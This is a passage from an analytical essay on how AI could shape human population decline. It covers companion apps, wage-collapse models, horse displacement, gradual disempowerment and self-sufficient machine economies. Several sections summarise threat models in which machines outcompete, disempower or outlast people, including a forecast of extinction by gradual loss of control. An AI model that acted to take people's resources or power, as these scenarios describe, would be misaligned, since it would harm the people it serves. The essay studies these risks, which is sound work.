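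Even a reliable estimate for phones would be only indirect evidence about AI. A phone mostly connects its user to other people and things people have made, while an AI companion can take another person's place, so it might have a larger effect on how many couples form. But much of the measured effect of phones came from fewer unintended births among the young, and there are fewer of those left to prevent, because the American teenage birth rate has fallen by about 70 percent since 2007. A four-year study also can't show whether women who avoided a birth at 19 had fewer children overall or the same number later.

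### Artificial partners

*Digital Desire*, a 2026 review by Grace, Li and Ajao-Rotimi, covers 32 studies of relationships between people and AI. Some were surveys of companion app users or interviews with them, with 8 to 1,131 participants each, and others were analyses of what users had written, including up to 30,000 conversations. Most participants were in their twenties and thirties, the ages at which people in rich countries usually have children.

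Users described comfort, relief from stress and help with social anxiety. Some also became dependent on the AI or withdrew from other people, and some studies reported less motivation to look for a human partner. Grace and her colleagues consider it plausible that this will delay relationships and reduce sex between partners, and therefore births. They found no study that measured births, and they say researchers need to follow people over time to confirm any effect.

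Surveys taken only once, after people have started using companion apps, can't show whether the apps reduce interest in human relationships. Someone who has given up on dating has more reason to download an artificial partner, so users could be less interested in human relationships even if the apps had no effect on them. For a shy person, practice with an AI might even lead to a human relationship. Following people over time would help distinguish these possibilities.

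The effect on births would also have to be very widespread to matter much for the human population. If world fertility fell from 2.25 children per woman to 1.5 entirely because people chose artificial partners, a third of the women who would have become mothers would remain childless, assuming the others had families of the usual size. Companion apps would have to become a normal substitute for marriage in Nigeria and Pakistan as well as in California.

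People who prefer an artificial partner may still want to be parents. Many users in the review wanted children with their AI partner, and some reported that the AI was "pregnant". This mostly shows how absorbing the role-play can be, but it also suggests that people without a human partner can still want a family. A woman in this position could use donated sperm, although a man would need much more help.

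AI could also help people find partners. Adserà cites research showing that online platforms, which use algorithms to recommend partners, have been the most common way for American couples to meet since 2013. In Germany, highly educated women were more likely to marry when they met partners online, partly because they could find men who shared their views on marriage and equality. Better matching could raise births if it helped people who want children find a partner sooner. So far, though, there is stronger evidence that dating apps pair people with similar education than that they lead to more children.

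### An economic model in which AI raises fertility

If AI makes people richer, they might have more children because they can afford them, or fewer because time away from work would lose them more income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) presents a mathematical model that includes both effects, in which AI slightly raises fertility.

Each household in the model has one unit of time. Raising a child takes a fraction κ of it, and the household spends the rest working for a wage w. It also receives dividends d, because workers own the firms. With n children, its income is:

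w × (1 − κn) + d

Having another child therefore costs κw, the wages that the parents give up. Children cost nothing else in this model.

Yango assumes that households always divide their full income in the same proportions between their own consumption, their retirement and children. Full income is what they would have if they worked all the time, w + d. With his settings, children get about 35 percent. Dividing that amount by the cost of one child gives the number of children:

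n = 0.35 × (w + d) / (κw) = (0.35/κ) × (1 + d/w)

The wage affects fertility only through the ratio of dividends to wages. A household with no dividends has the same number of children however much its wage rises, because the cost of each child rises in proportion to its income. Extra dividends raise a household's income without raising the cost of its time, so it has more children. Yango sets κ at 0.195 so that households start with two children, which implies that dividends are worth about 13 percent of a full-time wage. The table applies the formula to other cases.

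| Situation | Full-time wage | Dividends | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Wages and dividends both double | 200 | 26 | 2.0 |
| Only wages double | 200 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Only dividends double | 100 | 26 | 2.2 |
| Wages halve, dividends double | 50 | 26 | 2.7 |
| Wages halve, dividends disappear | 50 | 0 | 1.8 |

In the main simulation, an improvement in AI raises output by about 0.11 percent and wages by about 0.027 percent. Firms' profits grow faster than wages, so fertility rises slightly. A rise in life expectancy has a larger effect, lowering fertility by about 0.2 percent as people save more for retirement.

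Yango reports that this result depends on how easily AI can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when firms can more easily swap one input for another. Yango sets it at 2, and AI lowers wages if it exceeds 3.03. He considers that implausible because estimates for ordinary capital mostly lie between 0.4 and 1.3. But those estimates describe machines that people operate. A superintelligence would be a much closer substitute for a worker, so elasticities above 3.03 matter most here.

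He is also inconsistent about what happens in that case, saying in some passages that the effect on fertility reverses and in others that it fades to nothing. The formula implies that if wages fall while dividends rise, parents will have more children, because they give up less pay by spending time on them.

The formula greatly overstates how many children people would have after losing their livelihood. A household with hardly any wage and no dividends still has 1.8 children, because the model assumes that children need only time, not food or housing. If AI's profits went to a small number of shareholders, most families would be in roughly this position, and incomes below subsistence would limit how many children they could raise. The model also describes a temporary improvement in AI rather than a permanent replacement of workers, and its working population doubles every generation even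 though households have two children. It helps show why the distribution of AI's profits matters, but it is much less useful for forecasting births.

### Flexible work and cheaper care

AI could give parents more time as well as more money. Working from home gives some idea of how much difference the extra time might make. In *Work from Home and Fertility*, Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in 38 countries and found that women had 0.32 more children over their lives when both partners worked from home at least one day a week than when neither did. In the United States the difference was 0.47.

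Parents may look for jobs that let them stay at home, so having children could be the reason they work from home. Davis and his colleagues therefore also asked American workers how a lasting change in their own situation would affect their plans. Women aged 20 to 39 said they would plan 0.15 more children if they gained the option to work from home and 0.10 fewer if they lost it.

They then found that when the share of jobs advertised as allowing work from home rose by ten percentage points in a woman's occupation and state, women who had been 25 to 40 in 2019 had 4.5 percent more actual births in the one-year window covered by later surveys. If remote work caused the difference, it produced 68,000 extra American births in 2024, or about 2 percent of the total.

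All three approaches point in the same direction, so it is fairly likely that flexibility raises births. The best guide to the size of this effect is the change in planned children, which is modest. American fertility was 1.62 children per woman in 2023, so an extra 0.15 would close less than a third of the gap to replacement level. Some of the extra births in 2024 may have been children couples would otherwise have had later.

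AI may not give people this kind of flexibility. The jobs people can do from home are mostly computer work, which AI can also do. Adserà cites research finding that workers whose jobs benefited from AI ended up working longer hours, partly because employers used AI to monitor them. More remote work could let parents collect their children from school, but it could also lead employers to expect answers at any hour. Parents would benefit much more reliably if AI made people productive enough for governments to shorten the working week.

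Machines could also do more of the work at home. Adserà reports a survey in which 65 AI researchers in Japan and the UK estimated how much of the time spent on 17 household tasks machines could save within ten years. On average, they estimated 39 percent, with 44 percent for housework but only 28 percent for caring for people. Many women hesitate to have a child because they expect to do most of this work, so a machine that cooked and cleaned might affect their decision more than the hours saved would suggest.

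In Yango's model, reducing the time childcare takes affects fertility much more than making parents richer does. Fertility is inversely proportional to the time each child takes, so if a robot nanny did 28 percent of the work, families would grow from 2 children to nearly 2.8. Real parents would probably respond less. Gary Becker's account of family size suggests that they might spend the saved time on the children they already had. They might also refuse to leave a baby with a robot, however well it performed.

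In a comment on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader makes a good objection to hopes for robot nannies, suggesting that robot husbands and wives "might be much easier" to build and could cause a "total fertility crash in a generation". A companion only has to talk well, which AI can already do, whereas a nanny has to lift a wet toddler safely out of a bath. If artificial partners arrive decades before robot nannies, births could fall for some time before any help with children raised them.

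### Artificial wombs and life without work

Longer fertile lives would help people who start late. Clinics already use AI to choose embryos and plan hormone treatment for in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, and Adserà says AI could improve the treatment's success rates. At present the treatment mostly benefits people who can pay for it. The same commenter on Hanson's blog expects most older mothers to have only one child, and sees frozen eggs as an excuse to keep delaying. Treatments that worked reliably at 50 or 60 could give women time to have more children, but people could also respond by postponing children further.

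An artificial womb, a machine that carried a fetus from conception to birth, would spare women the pain, danger and career interruption of pregnancy. It would also let women have children after they could no longer carry one, and let single men have children without a surrogate. But parents would still have to raise the child for eighteen years, which accounts for most of the cost of having one. On its own, an artificial womb would probably do more to help people who already badly want children than to persuade others to have them.

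Together with capable robot nannies, it could matter far more. Births have always depended on enough people wanting to be parents, but a government worried about its shrinking population could then produce and raise children whom no parents had asked for. There are strong moral objections to this, and children raised by machines might grow up badly. But a shrinking society would have centuries to reconsider, and people could use this method to rebuild even a very small population. Low birth rates could then end humanity only if everyone able to use the technology chose not to, or if machines prevented them from using it.

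If machines did all the paid work, raising children might become one of the last jobs that people felt only a person could do. Parents would no longer have to give up a career, and parenthood might give them much of the purpose and status that people once found at work. The Haredim offer some evidence that people can have large families without paid work, since many Haredi fathers have no job. But their religion strongly encourages both study and children, and a secular population with a guaranteed income might prefer travel or games.

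### What data would show the net effect?

The best evidence would come from another accident like AT&T's monopoly. If one country restricted AI companions and a similar neighbour didn't, or if AI replaced the same kind of worker years earlier in some regions than in others, researchers could compare births before and after. They would need to know that births in the two places had long followed similar trends beforehand, which was the weakest part of the iPhone study. They would also need to measure job losses among men and women separately and find out who received the profits, because these could affect births in opposite directions.

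Researchers could test the effect of artificial partners with a randomized trial. They could recruit single people who had never used a companion app, give a random half of them free access, and record how many in each group began living with a human partner over several years. A similar trial could give some couples a household robot and compare how many couples in each group had another child. These trials would miss society-wide effects, such as the disappearance of places where single people meet, but they would separate the effect of the technology from existing differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't.

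Annual birth rates would quickly show a sudden change, but completed family sizes will take much longer to reflect it. A woman who was 20 in 2023, soon after chatbots came into wide use, won't turn 45 until 2048. Until then, the number of children women have had by 30 would give an early indication, especially alongside surveys of whether childless people still want a family.

National averages could still mislead researchers about extinction, because high-fertility groups that AI didn't affect could eventually reverse the decline. Researchers would need separate data on those groups. Many Haredi Jews, one such group, already use the internet, so researchers could start now to survey Haredi households and record both AI use and births in each one.

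## Could competition with machines shrink the human population?

The human population might also shrink without people choosing it or anyone killing them. If machines could do every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive, people could lose the income they need to live and raise families. Research on industrial robots has found little sign of an overall fall in births, but those robots could do only some jobs.

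### How wages could fall below the cost of living

The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start with machines that can replace workers perfectly. Total labour is then human labour, H, plus machine labour, M. Combined with capital, K, it produces:

output = F(K, H + M)

The wage is the amount that one more unit of labour adds to output. Each new machine makes labour more plentiful, which lowers the wage. It also makes capital scarcer relative to labour, which raises the return to capital. Labour loses exactly as much from this change in prices as the owners of capital gain.

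The fall in wages may not last, because people and machines can also build more capital. If capital grows as fast as labour, the wage returns to its old level. Workers then receive a shrinking share of total income but can buy as much as before. They do worse if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land.

Suppose there is one worker for each plot of land, and each plot produces:

output = 100 × labour^0.7

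Labour receives 70 percent of the output and the landowner 30 percent. The table shows what happens as machines are added alongside the one human worker on each plot.

| Labour per plot | Output per plot | Wage | Rent per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 10 | 501 | 35 | 150 |
| 100 | 2,512 | 18 | 754 |
| 1,000 | 12,589 | 9 | 3,777 |

By the last row, the economy produces 126 times as much as at the start, but the wage has fallen by seven-eighths. Suppose a worker needs a third of a plot for housing and food. Renting it costs 10 at the start, when the wage is 70, and 1,259 at the end, when the wage is 9.

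Owners keep adding machines as long as each one earns more than it costs to build and run, so wages fall towards the cost of a machine that does the same work, even if that is less than a person needs to survive. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people can't stay productive on a wage too low to live on. Without other support, they would end up unemployed rather than working for very low pay.

One objection is that people can gain from trading even with someone who is better than them at everything, a principle called comparative advantage. People could therefore probably always find something to sell, but they might not earn enough from it to cover their rent.

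Korinek and Stiglitz describe a new Malthusian race between people and AI systems. People's need for food and space changes slowly, while the same amount of energy and silicon supports more and more machine work. A shrinking population would no longer protect wages, as it did in Malthus's account, where a smaller population lived better. In the last row of the table, people supply a thousandth of the labour, so the wage would hardly change if half of them disappeared.

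The early stages might look like ordinary prosperity. At first, machines would mainly need materials that people rarely buy for themselves, such as silicon, and people would benefit from cheaper goods. Competition for land and energy would become fierce only later, as the machines multiplied.

Korinek and Stiglitz think the human population would shrink, even without starvation, if many people decided that "they cannot afford sufficient offspring to meet the human replacement rate" while giving those children the space, education and prospects they want for them.

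This is the weakest step in the argument, because fertility today is highest in some of the poorest countries. People who grew up poor in a machine economy might expect less for their children and have more of them. The population would then shrink only if incomes fell so low that many children died, a much harsher process than the one Korinek and Stiglitz describe.

### Ownership, taxes and transfers

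*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that leads from widespread use of AI to lost jobs, then to people who can't afford basic needs. The last step follows only if people have nothing to live on except their wages.

The worker in the example gets into trouble because someone else owns the land. A worker who owned a third of a plot could keep living there no matter how high rents rose. Ownership would also bring back a version of Malthus's correction. If a landowning population shrank, each heir would inherit more land, and families could afford more children again.

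Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people could survive in this way on a kind of human "reservation". They worry that the owners would sell their land, because AI systems could earn more from it and so offer more for it, and because people may be less patient than machines. One remedy would be to forbid people to sell their land to AI systems and to give them permanent rights to a supply of energy. A government could instead pay everyone an income that rose with the prices of land and energy.

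A land tax could pay for that income without discouraging production, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. In the last row of the table, less than 2 percent of the increase in rent would bring each worker's income back up to 70, but that wouldn't cover the 1,259 a worker would now owe in rent. Restoring the worker's old standard of living, including the third of a plot, would take about 35 percent of the increase.

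The economy could easily support everyone, but keeping people at their old standard of living would use about a tenth of its output, because the land they lived on would be so valuable for other purposes. Whoever controlled the machines would have a lasting incentive to take that land.

All these remedies depend on someone enforcing people's rights. Korinek and Stiglitz assume that superintelligent machines wouldn't cancel those rights, but they doubt that people could stop machines that tried. They compare people in that position to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

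### What happened to the horses

American horses are an example of a population of workers that machines replaced. The United States had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915, 13.9 million in 1940 and 3.1 million in 1960 (Kilby 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). The decline began earlier in towns, where cars and lorries replaced horses, than on farms, where tractors did. The number of horses kept outside farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925 (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*).

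Most of the overall decline came from breeding fewer animals. By 1925, the price of a horse, adjusted for inflation, was less than half what it had been in 1915, and breeders responded quickly. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. A lasting 10 percent fall in this ratio reduced the number of foals, relative to the total number of animals, by about 7 to 9 percent.

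*Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from about 1925, reported that motors were bringing the American horse to "the verge of race suicide". People at the time used "race suicide" to describe falling human birth rates. Some authorities quoted in the item expected a shortage to push horse prices up again.

By 1931, the US Department of Agriculture estimated that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to keep numbers steady, a shortfall of about 650,000 a year. In Kilby's figures, the population fell by about 440,000 a year between 1930 and 1935, so the lack of foals was more than enough to explain the decline. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

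Slaughter became important later. In 1940, the number slaughtered in federally inspected plants equaled 6 percent of that year's fall in the number on farms. From 1948 to 1958, it averaged about 40 percent of the yearly fall (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). Most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

From 1940 to 1958, these plants slaughtered about 3.4 million animals, equal to about 30 percent of the 11.4 million fall in population. Slaughter probably contributed less than that to the fall, since some of those animals would soon have died anyway, although the figures leave out any killed elsewhere. Csorba has no figures for the years before 1940, when about half the decline took place, but Olmstead and Rhode say relatively few displaced animals went to slaughter through the 1940s.

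Horses also lost the land that had fed them. In 1915, growing their feed took 93 million acres of American cropland. By 1960 it took 5 million, and farmers were using most of the rest to produce food and fibre for people. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that something close to this could happen to people.

But horses had no control over their numbers. Their owners decided which horses would breed and castrated most of the males. In 1920 the United States had more than 8 million geldings and only 129,000 stallions. Horses also couldn't own land or shares in tractor companies, or vote to tax tractors. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and many own property. For human numbers to fall in the same way, people would first have to lose most of their economic and political power.

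The horses' later recovery also depended on their owners. Kilby reports that there were about 9.2 million horses in the United States in 2003, because people had taken up riding and keeping them for pleasure. People who had lost all power might also survive because machines chose to keep them, but they would have no way to make the machines do so.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could lose that power without any machine rebelling. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well largely because these systems depend on people. If machines took over people's roles, that dependence would end, and voting and other deliberate forms of control would weaken too.

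In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Firms therefore need people both as workers and as customers. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to rivals that used machines to make decisions faster. As people's share of spending shrank, companies would have less reason to produce what people need.

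Rising wages wouldn't prove that people were safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task.

Competition with machines could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. In the relative case, people remain comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs. Land and energy become expensive, while entertainment and artificial company, the main alternatives to family life, come to cost almost nothing. That combination would be especially bad for birth rates because families need space and food.

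Culture has also depended on people. A harmful belief can spread widely, but it tends to disappear if it ruins the communities that hold it. Kulveit and colleagues think machines could sustain such beliefs without human followers. For example, a movement against having children would normally lose members in each generation, but if machines kept promoting it, it could keep recruiting, perhaps even from insular high-fertility groups such as the Amish.

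Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that ruins its citizens loses its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes.

A basic income funded by machine output would rescue people from low wages only for as long as the government chose to keep paying it. Citizens would come to depend on the state just as it stopped needing them.

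Kulveit and colleagues conclude that disempowerment would be permanent and worldwide. They say it "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes" because people need substantial resources to flourish. But they don't explain in detail how powerlessness would lead to extinction. Most people in history raised families despite having little say over how they were governed.

They also cite a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50 percent chance that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thinks the last survivors would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. Low birth rates couldn't cause extinction nearly that fast, even if all births stopped at once. Critch expects pollution, resource depletion or war to kill people, so he is forecasting violent extinction, even though people would lose control gradually.

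*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the account by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could cause unrest that interrupts AI's progress, and companies might struggle to pay for new machines if their customers had no money. But competing governments might keep paying for AI through a crisis, and machines might become customers themselves.

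People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. This is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but voters would still have considerable power at the start and could set up land taxes or protected ownership then. Such reforms would be much harder to win once governments no longer needed voters.

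Another possible defence is for people to own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to industrialists. The example supports their claim about power better than their claim about extinction, because the aristocrats didn't die out for lack of money to raise children.

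People might also use their own AI systems to defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues propose such delegates, among other measures, but they warn that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did what its user asked. Each company's machines might earn it the profits it wanted while the companies together priced people out of housing. To prevent this, delegates would have to negotiate limits that bound everyone, including companies and governments that would do better without such limits.

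There is a serious case that people could lose much of their influence, but a considerably weaker one that they would die out. Extinction would require the remaining protections to fail everywhere, and for long enough that no group could keep enough land to sustain itself.

### Competition that favours other minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a related danger two decades earlier. *The future of human evolution* (2004) considers how evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating "all forms of being that we care about".

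In one of his scenarios, minds running on computers hand more and more of their functions to specialised programs because this makes them more efficient. Eventually the system may do everything a mind can do without anyone in it being conscious. In another, competition favours minds that work constantly over those that spend time on love, play or humour. Both kinds of civilisation could be enormously productive, and the second could descend from humans.

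Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits helped intelligent beings survive and multiply. Such a policy might tax the most ruthless competitors or limit how fast they could copy themselves. Enforcing it would require an authority strong enough to restrain everyone, and that authority could itself become dangerous.

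In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), as summarised by Kulveit and colleagues, competition fills the economy with short-lived copies of the uploaded minds of a few exceptionally productive people. Because these workers are human minds, Hanson's future keeps much more of human nature than Bostrom's darkest scenario does. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection tends to favour selfish species, probably including future AIs, and that this could lead to human extinction.

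Selection can favor machines without making humans disappear. If the human population stayed at 8 billion while machines multiplied a millionfold, people would become a tiny share of all intelligent beings without families having fewer children. People would die out only if the machines also took the resources people live on. Competition therefore threatens the human population mainly where people can't protect their property, or where machines have more to gain by taking it than by trading.

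### Is a forced decline still demographic?

If machines caused people to lose their land and income, and people had too few children for too long as a result, humanity's end would fit the definition of demographic extinction. But it wouldn't be a chosen handover. A couple might decide against a second child because an AI company had outbid them for a larger home, without agreeing to leave the world to machines.

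Surveys could help distinguish a forced decline from a voluntary one. If people still wanted two or three children but had fewer as housing and energy became more expensive, lost resources would be a likely cause. If they wanted fewer children even when they could easily afford them, changing preferences would be a better explanation.

Poverty could also raise death rates. If people who had lost their farms starved, and their deaths reduced the population faster than it could recover, the decline would become a violent extinction as defined here, even if no person or machine intended to kill anyone.

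## Could machines carry on without people?

Machines would outlast humanity for long only if they could maintain and replace themselves. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposes treating this ability as a separate milestone, in which a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Such a population would need chips, robots, factories and power stations as well as software.

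A population of machines would have its own net reproduction rate. If the machines built fewer replacements than wore out, their numbers would shrink, just as a human population's would. If a tenth of the remaining machines broke each year and no new ones could be made, half would be gone in under seven years, and only about 5,000 of every million would still work after 50 years.

A slow decline in births would give machines much more time to become self-sufficient than a sudden catastrophe would. If the population dwindled over centuries, people could go on repairing the machines, and teaching them to repair each other, for most of that time.

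### What would machines need?

Energy is probably the easiest requirement to meet for a few decades. Solar panels have no moving parts and often work for 25 years or more. The electronics that connect them to a grid tend to fail sooner, and storms bring down power lines. Coal and gas plants would stop much earlier without fuel deliveries. In the long run, machines would have to make new panels or generators.

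Making chips is much harder. The Dutch company ASML builds the equipment that prints the most advanced ones, and each of its top systems has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. Automatic vehicles already carry silicon wafers around modern chip factories, but people install, adjust and repair the equipment. Machines could use older chip designs, which are easier to make, but they would then need more hardware and energy to do the same computing.

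Mining is partly automated. Rio Tinto has run driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia for more than a decade, but people maintain them. Machines could also put off much of the mining by salvaging the enormous amounts of steel, copper and aluminium in abandoned cities.

Repair matters most, because everything else depends on it. It is harder to automate than factory work, where a robot can repeat one movement thousands of times in a place designed for it. A repair robot would have to find faults that nobody anticipated, reach them and often improvise. Repair robots would also break, so they would have to be able to fix each other.

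Finally, machines would need goals that didn't depend on human users. Nearly all production today ultimately serves people who buy things. Kevin Kelly's proposed economy, in which machines also consume, would remove some of that dependence. A standing instruction to keep a power grid running could be enough, even without a desire to survive, if the machines were free to do whatever it required. AI agents already pursue goals for hours without supervision, but nobody knows whether a system of machines would do so sensibly for centuries, as conditions changed in ways its designers hadn't imagined.

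A failure in any one of these areas could eventually stop the rest. An economy that made 99 percent of its own parts would still run down once it used up its stock of the other 1 percent.

### How few people could keep the machines running?

Until machines are self-sufficient, their survival depends on having enough people to look after them. In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the economist John Quiggin (2025) starts from a projection by Dean Spears in which the population halves every century after 2100 and reaches one billion around 2400.

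Quiggin points out that in the second half of the twentieth century, the rich countries of the OECD produced nearly everything a modern economy needs, apart from some raw materials, and their combined population didn't reach a billion until 1980. His second estimate uses the United States, where trade is only around 20 percent of output. He allows for 400 million Americans, 100 million people abroad who produce their imports, and another 100 million who supply those producers, for a total of 600 million.

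He also cites the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who put the minimum at 100 million. Quiggin says the population won't fall that low for nearly 1,000 years, but at the rate of decline he uses, it would take just over 700. With a net reproduction rate of 0.7, as in many rich countries today, it would take about 320 years from a peak of 10 billion.

These estimates are rough. The billion people in the OECD were younger than a shrinking population would be, so a larger share of them could work. Some work, such as designing a new generation of chips, also takes about as many engineers for one billion people as for eight billion. But automation should lower the minimum population, and one reader of Quiggin's post guesses that it could fall to between 500,000 and a million.

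Quiggin's argument gives good reason to think that falling birth rates won't shut down modern industry for at least two or three centuries. It also shows that a self-sufficient machine economy would have to do the work that hundreds of millions of people do now, or find much simpler ways of doing it.

### Would progress stall first?

Keeping existing technology going may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to build a self-sufficient machine economy. If progress depends on people, a shrinking population might never find out. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, examines what happens to the growth of knowledge when the population falls. The core equation is:

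growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

Here N is the number of people, A is the stock of knowledge, and the constant α measures how productive research is. The model assumes that a constant share of people do research. If λ is below 1, researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work as their number grows. If β is above zero, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

Suppose λ is 1 and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year. All the research that anyone will ever do then adds up to only 100 years of research at today's level, even though the decline goes on forever. Knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling. If knowledge is growing at a rate g when the population starts to shrink at a rate η, its final level relative to today's is:

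e^(g/η) if β is zero, or (1 + βg/η)^(1/β) if β is above zero

The table shows the ceiling when knowledge starts growing at 2 percent a year and living standards rise in proportion to knowledge. A β of 3 is close to estimates for the American economy.

| Population decline per year | Time to halve | Final living standards, β = 0 | Final living standards, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 55 times today's | 2.4 times today's |
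| 1% | 69 years | 7.4 times today's | 1.9 times today's |
| 2% | 35 years | 2.7 times today's | 1.6 times today's |

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones uses the term "Empty Planet result" for an outcome in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. In a version of the paper's model where people choose how many children to have, if society has too few children for too long, even a planner who wants the best for everyone can no longer prevent this outcome.

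In this model, people stay at least as rich as they are now until the end, because knowledge is never lost. Machines could carry on without people only if the knowledge needed to make them self-sufficient does not exceed the ceiling on what humanity will learn. If self-sufficiency took three times today's knowledge and the ceiling was 1.9 times, a shrinking humanity would never build machines that could outlast it.

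In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, Robin Hanson argues that total economic capacity will fall with the population unless full artificial general intelligence or an end to ageing comes first. Firms would lose the advantages of large-scale production. He expects innovation to fall even faster than the population, partly because older populations innovate less.

Hanson also thinks much of today's knowledge could be thrown away. If closed, high-fertility groups like the Amish inherit the world, they may have no use for chip factories. He proposes identifying the modern knowledge such groups would value for their own reasons, then simplifying it so they can use it on a small scale. Advanced AI is an unlikely candidate because it depends on the kind of large, connected economy these groups avoid.

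But this stall is a long way off. The world's population is still growing, and the main forecasts put its peak between the 2050s and the 2080s. The number of researchers could keep rising for some time after that as poorer countries educate more people. The stall would come too early for machines to be able to carry on without people only if the remaining progress took many decades longer than most AI developers expect.

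### How machine researchers change the result

Jones's ceiling exists because only people do research. If machines could do it equally well, N would become the number of people plus M, the equivalent number of machine researchers. Total research would then keep growing as long as M grew fast enough to make up for the falling number of people.

In the long run, knowledge would grow at λ/β times the growth rate of machine research effort, M. If λ is 1 and β is 3, knowledge could keep growing by 2 percent a year with no people left, as long as M grew by 6 percent a year. That isn't an extreme requirement, since human research effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

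The same work uses the equation to explore a much faster scenario, in which research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after AI matches the human contribution. Technology ends the decade at around 50 times its initial level, a gain that would otherwise take more than 300 years. The result depends heavily on whether so many researchers can usefully work at once. If researchers do the most easily divided tasks first, each further increase in research effort adds less.

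Some tasks might also remain too hard for machines. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work in a research project instantly, but people still have to do the rest, so projects go ten times faster. If the number of people later falls by nine-tenths, research returns to its original speed, and it keeps slowing as the population shrinks further. Partial automation would therefore delay Jones's result but not prevent it, unless machines kept taking over more of the remaining work.

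Economists disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which tasks that are hard to improve hold back growth even when AI generates ideas. It contrasts them with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Machines could carry on without people even if growth were never explosive, as long as they took over every task that requires a person while there were still people to do it.

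### How much research can machines do now?

Machines already do a considerable amount of AI research. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

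Models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of problems whose solutions a computer can check, but training one to choose a good research direction is harder when nobody will know for years whether the choice was right.

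OpenAI reported in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on such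 agents, so machines already do a substantial part of the research.

METR thinks that Anthropic, another leading developer, is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

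*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimate to calculate that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In Jones's equation with λ at 1, a population shrinking by 1 percent a year would take about 53 years to cancel a gain of that size. The comparison applies only to AI research at one company, but it shows how slowly population decline takes effect compared with current changes in AI.

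Lifland and his colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI.

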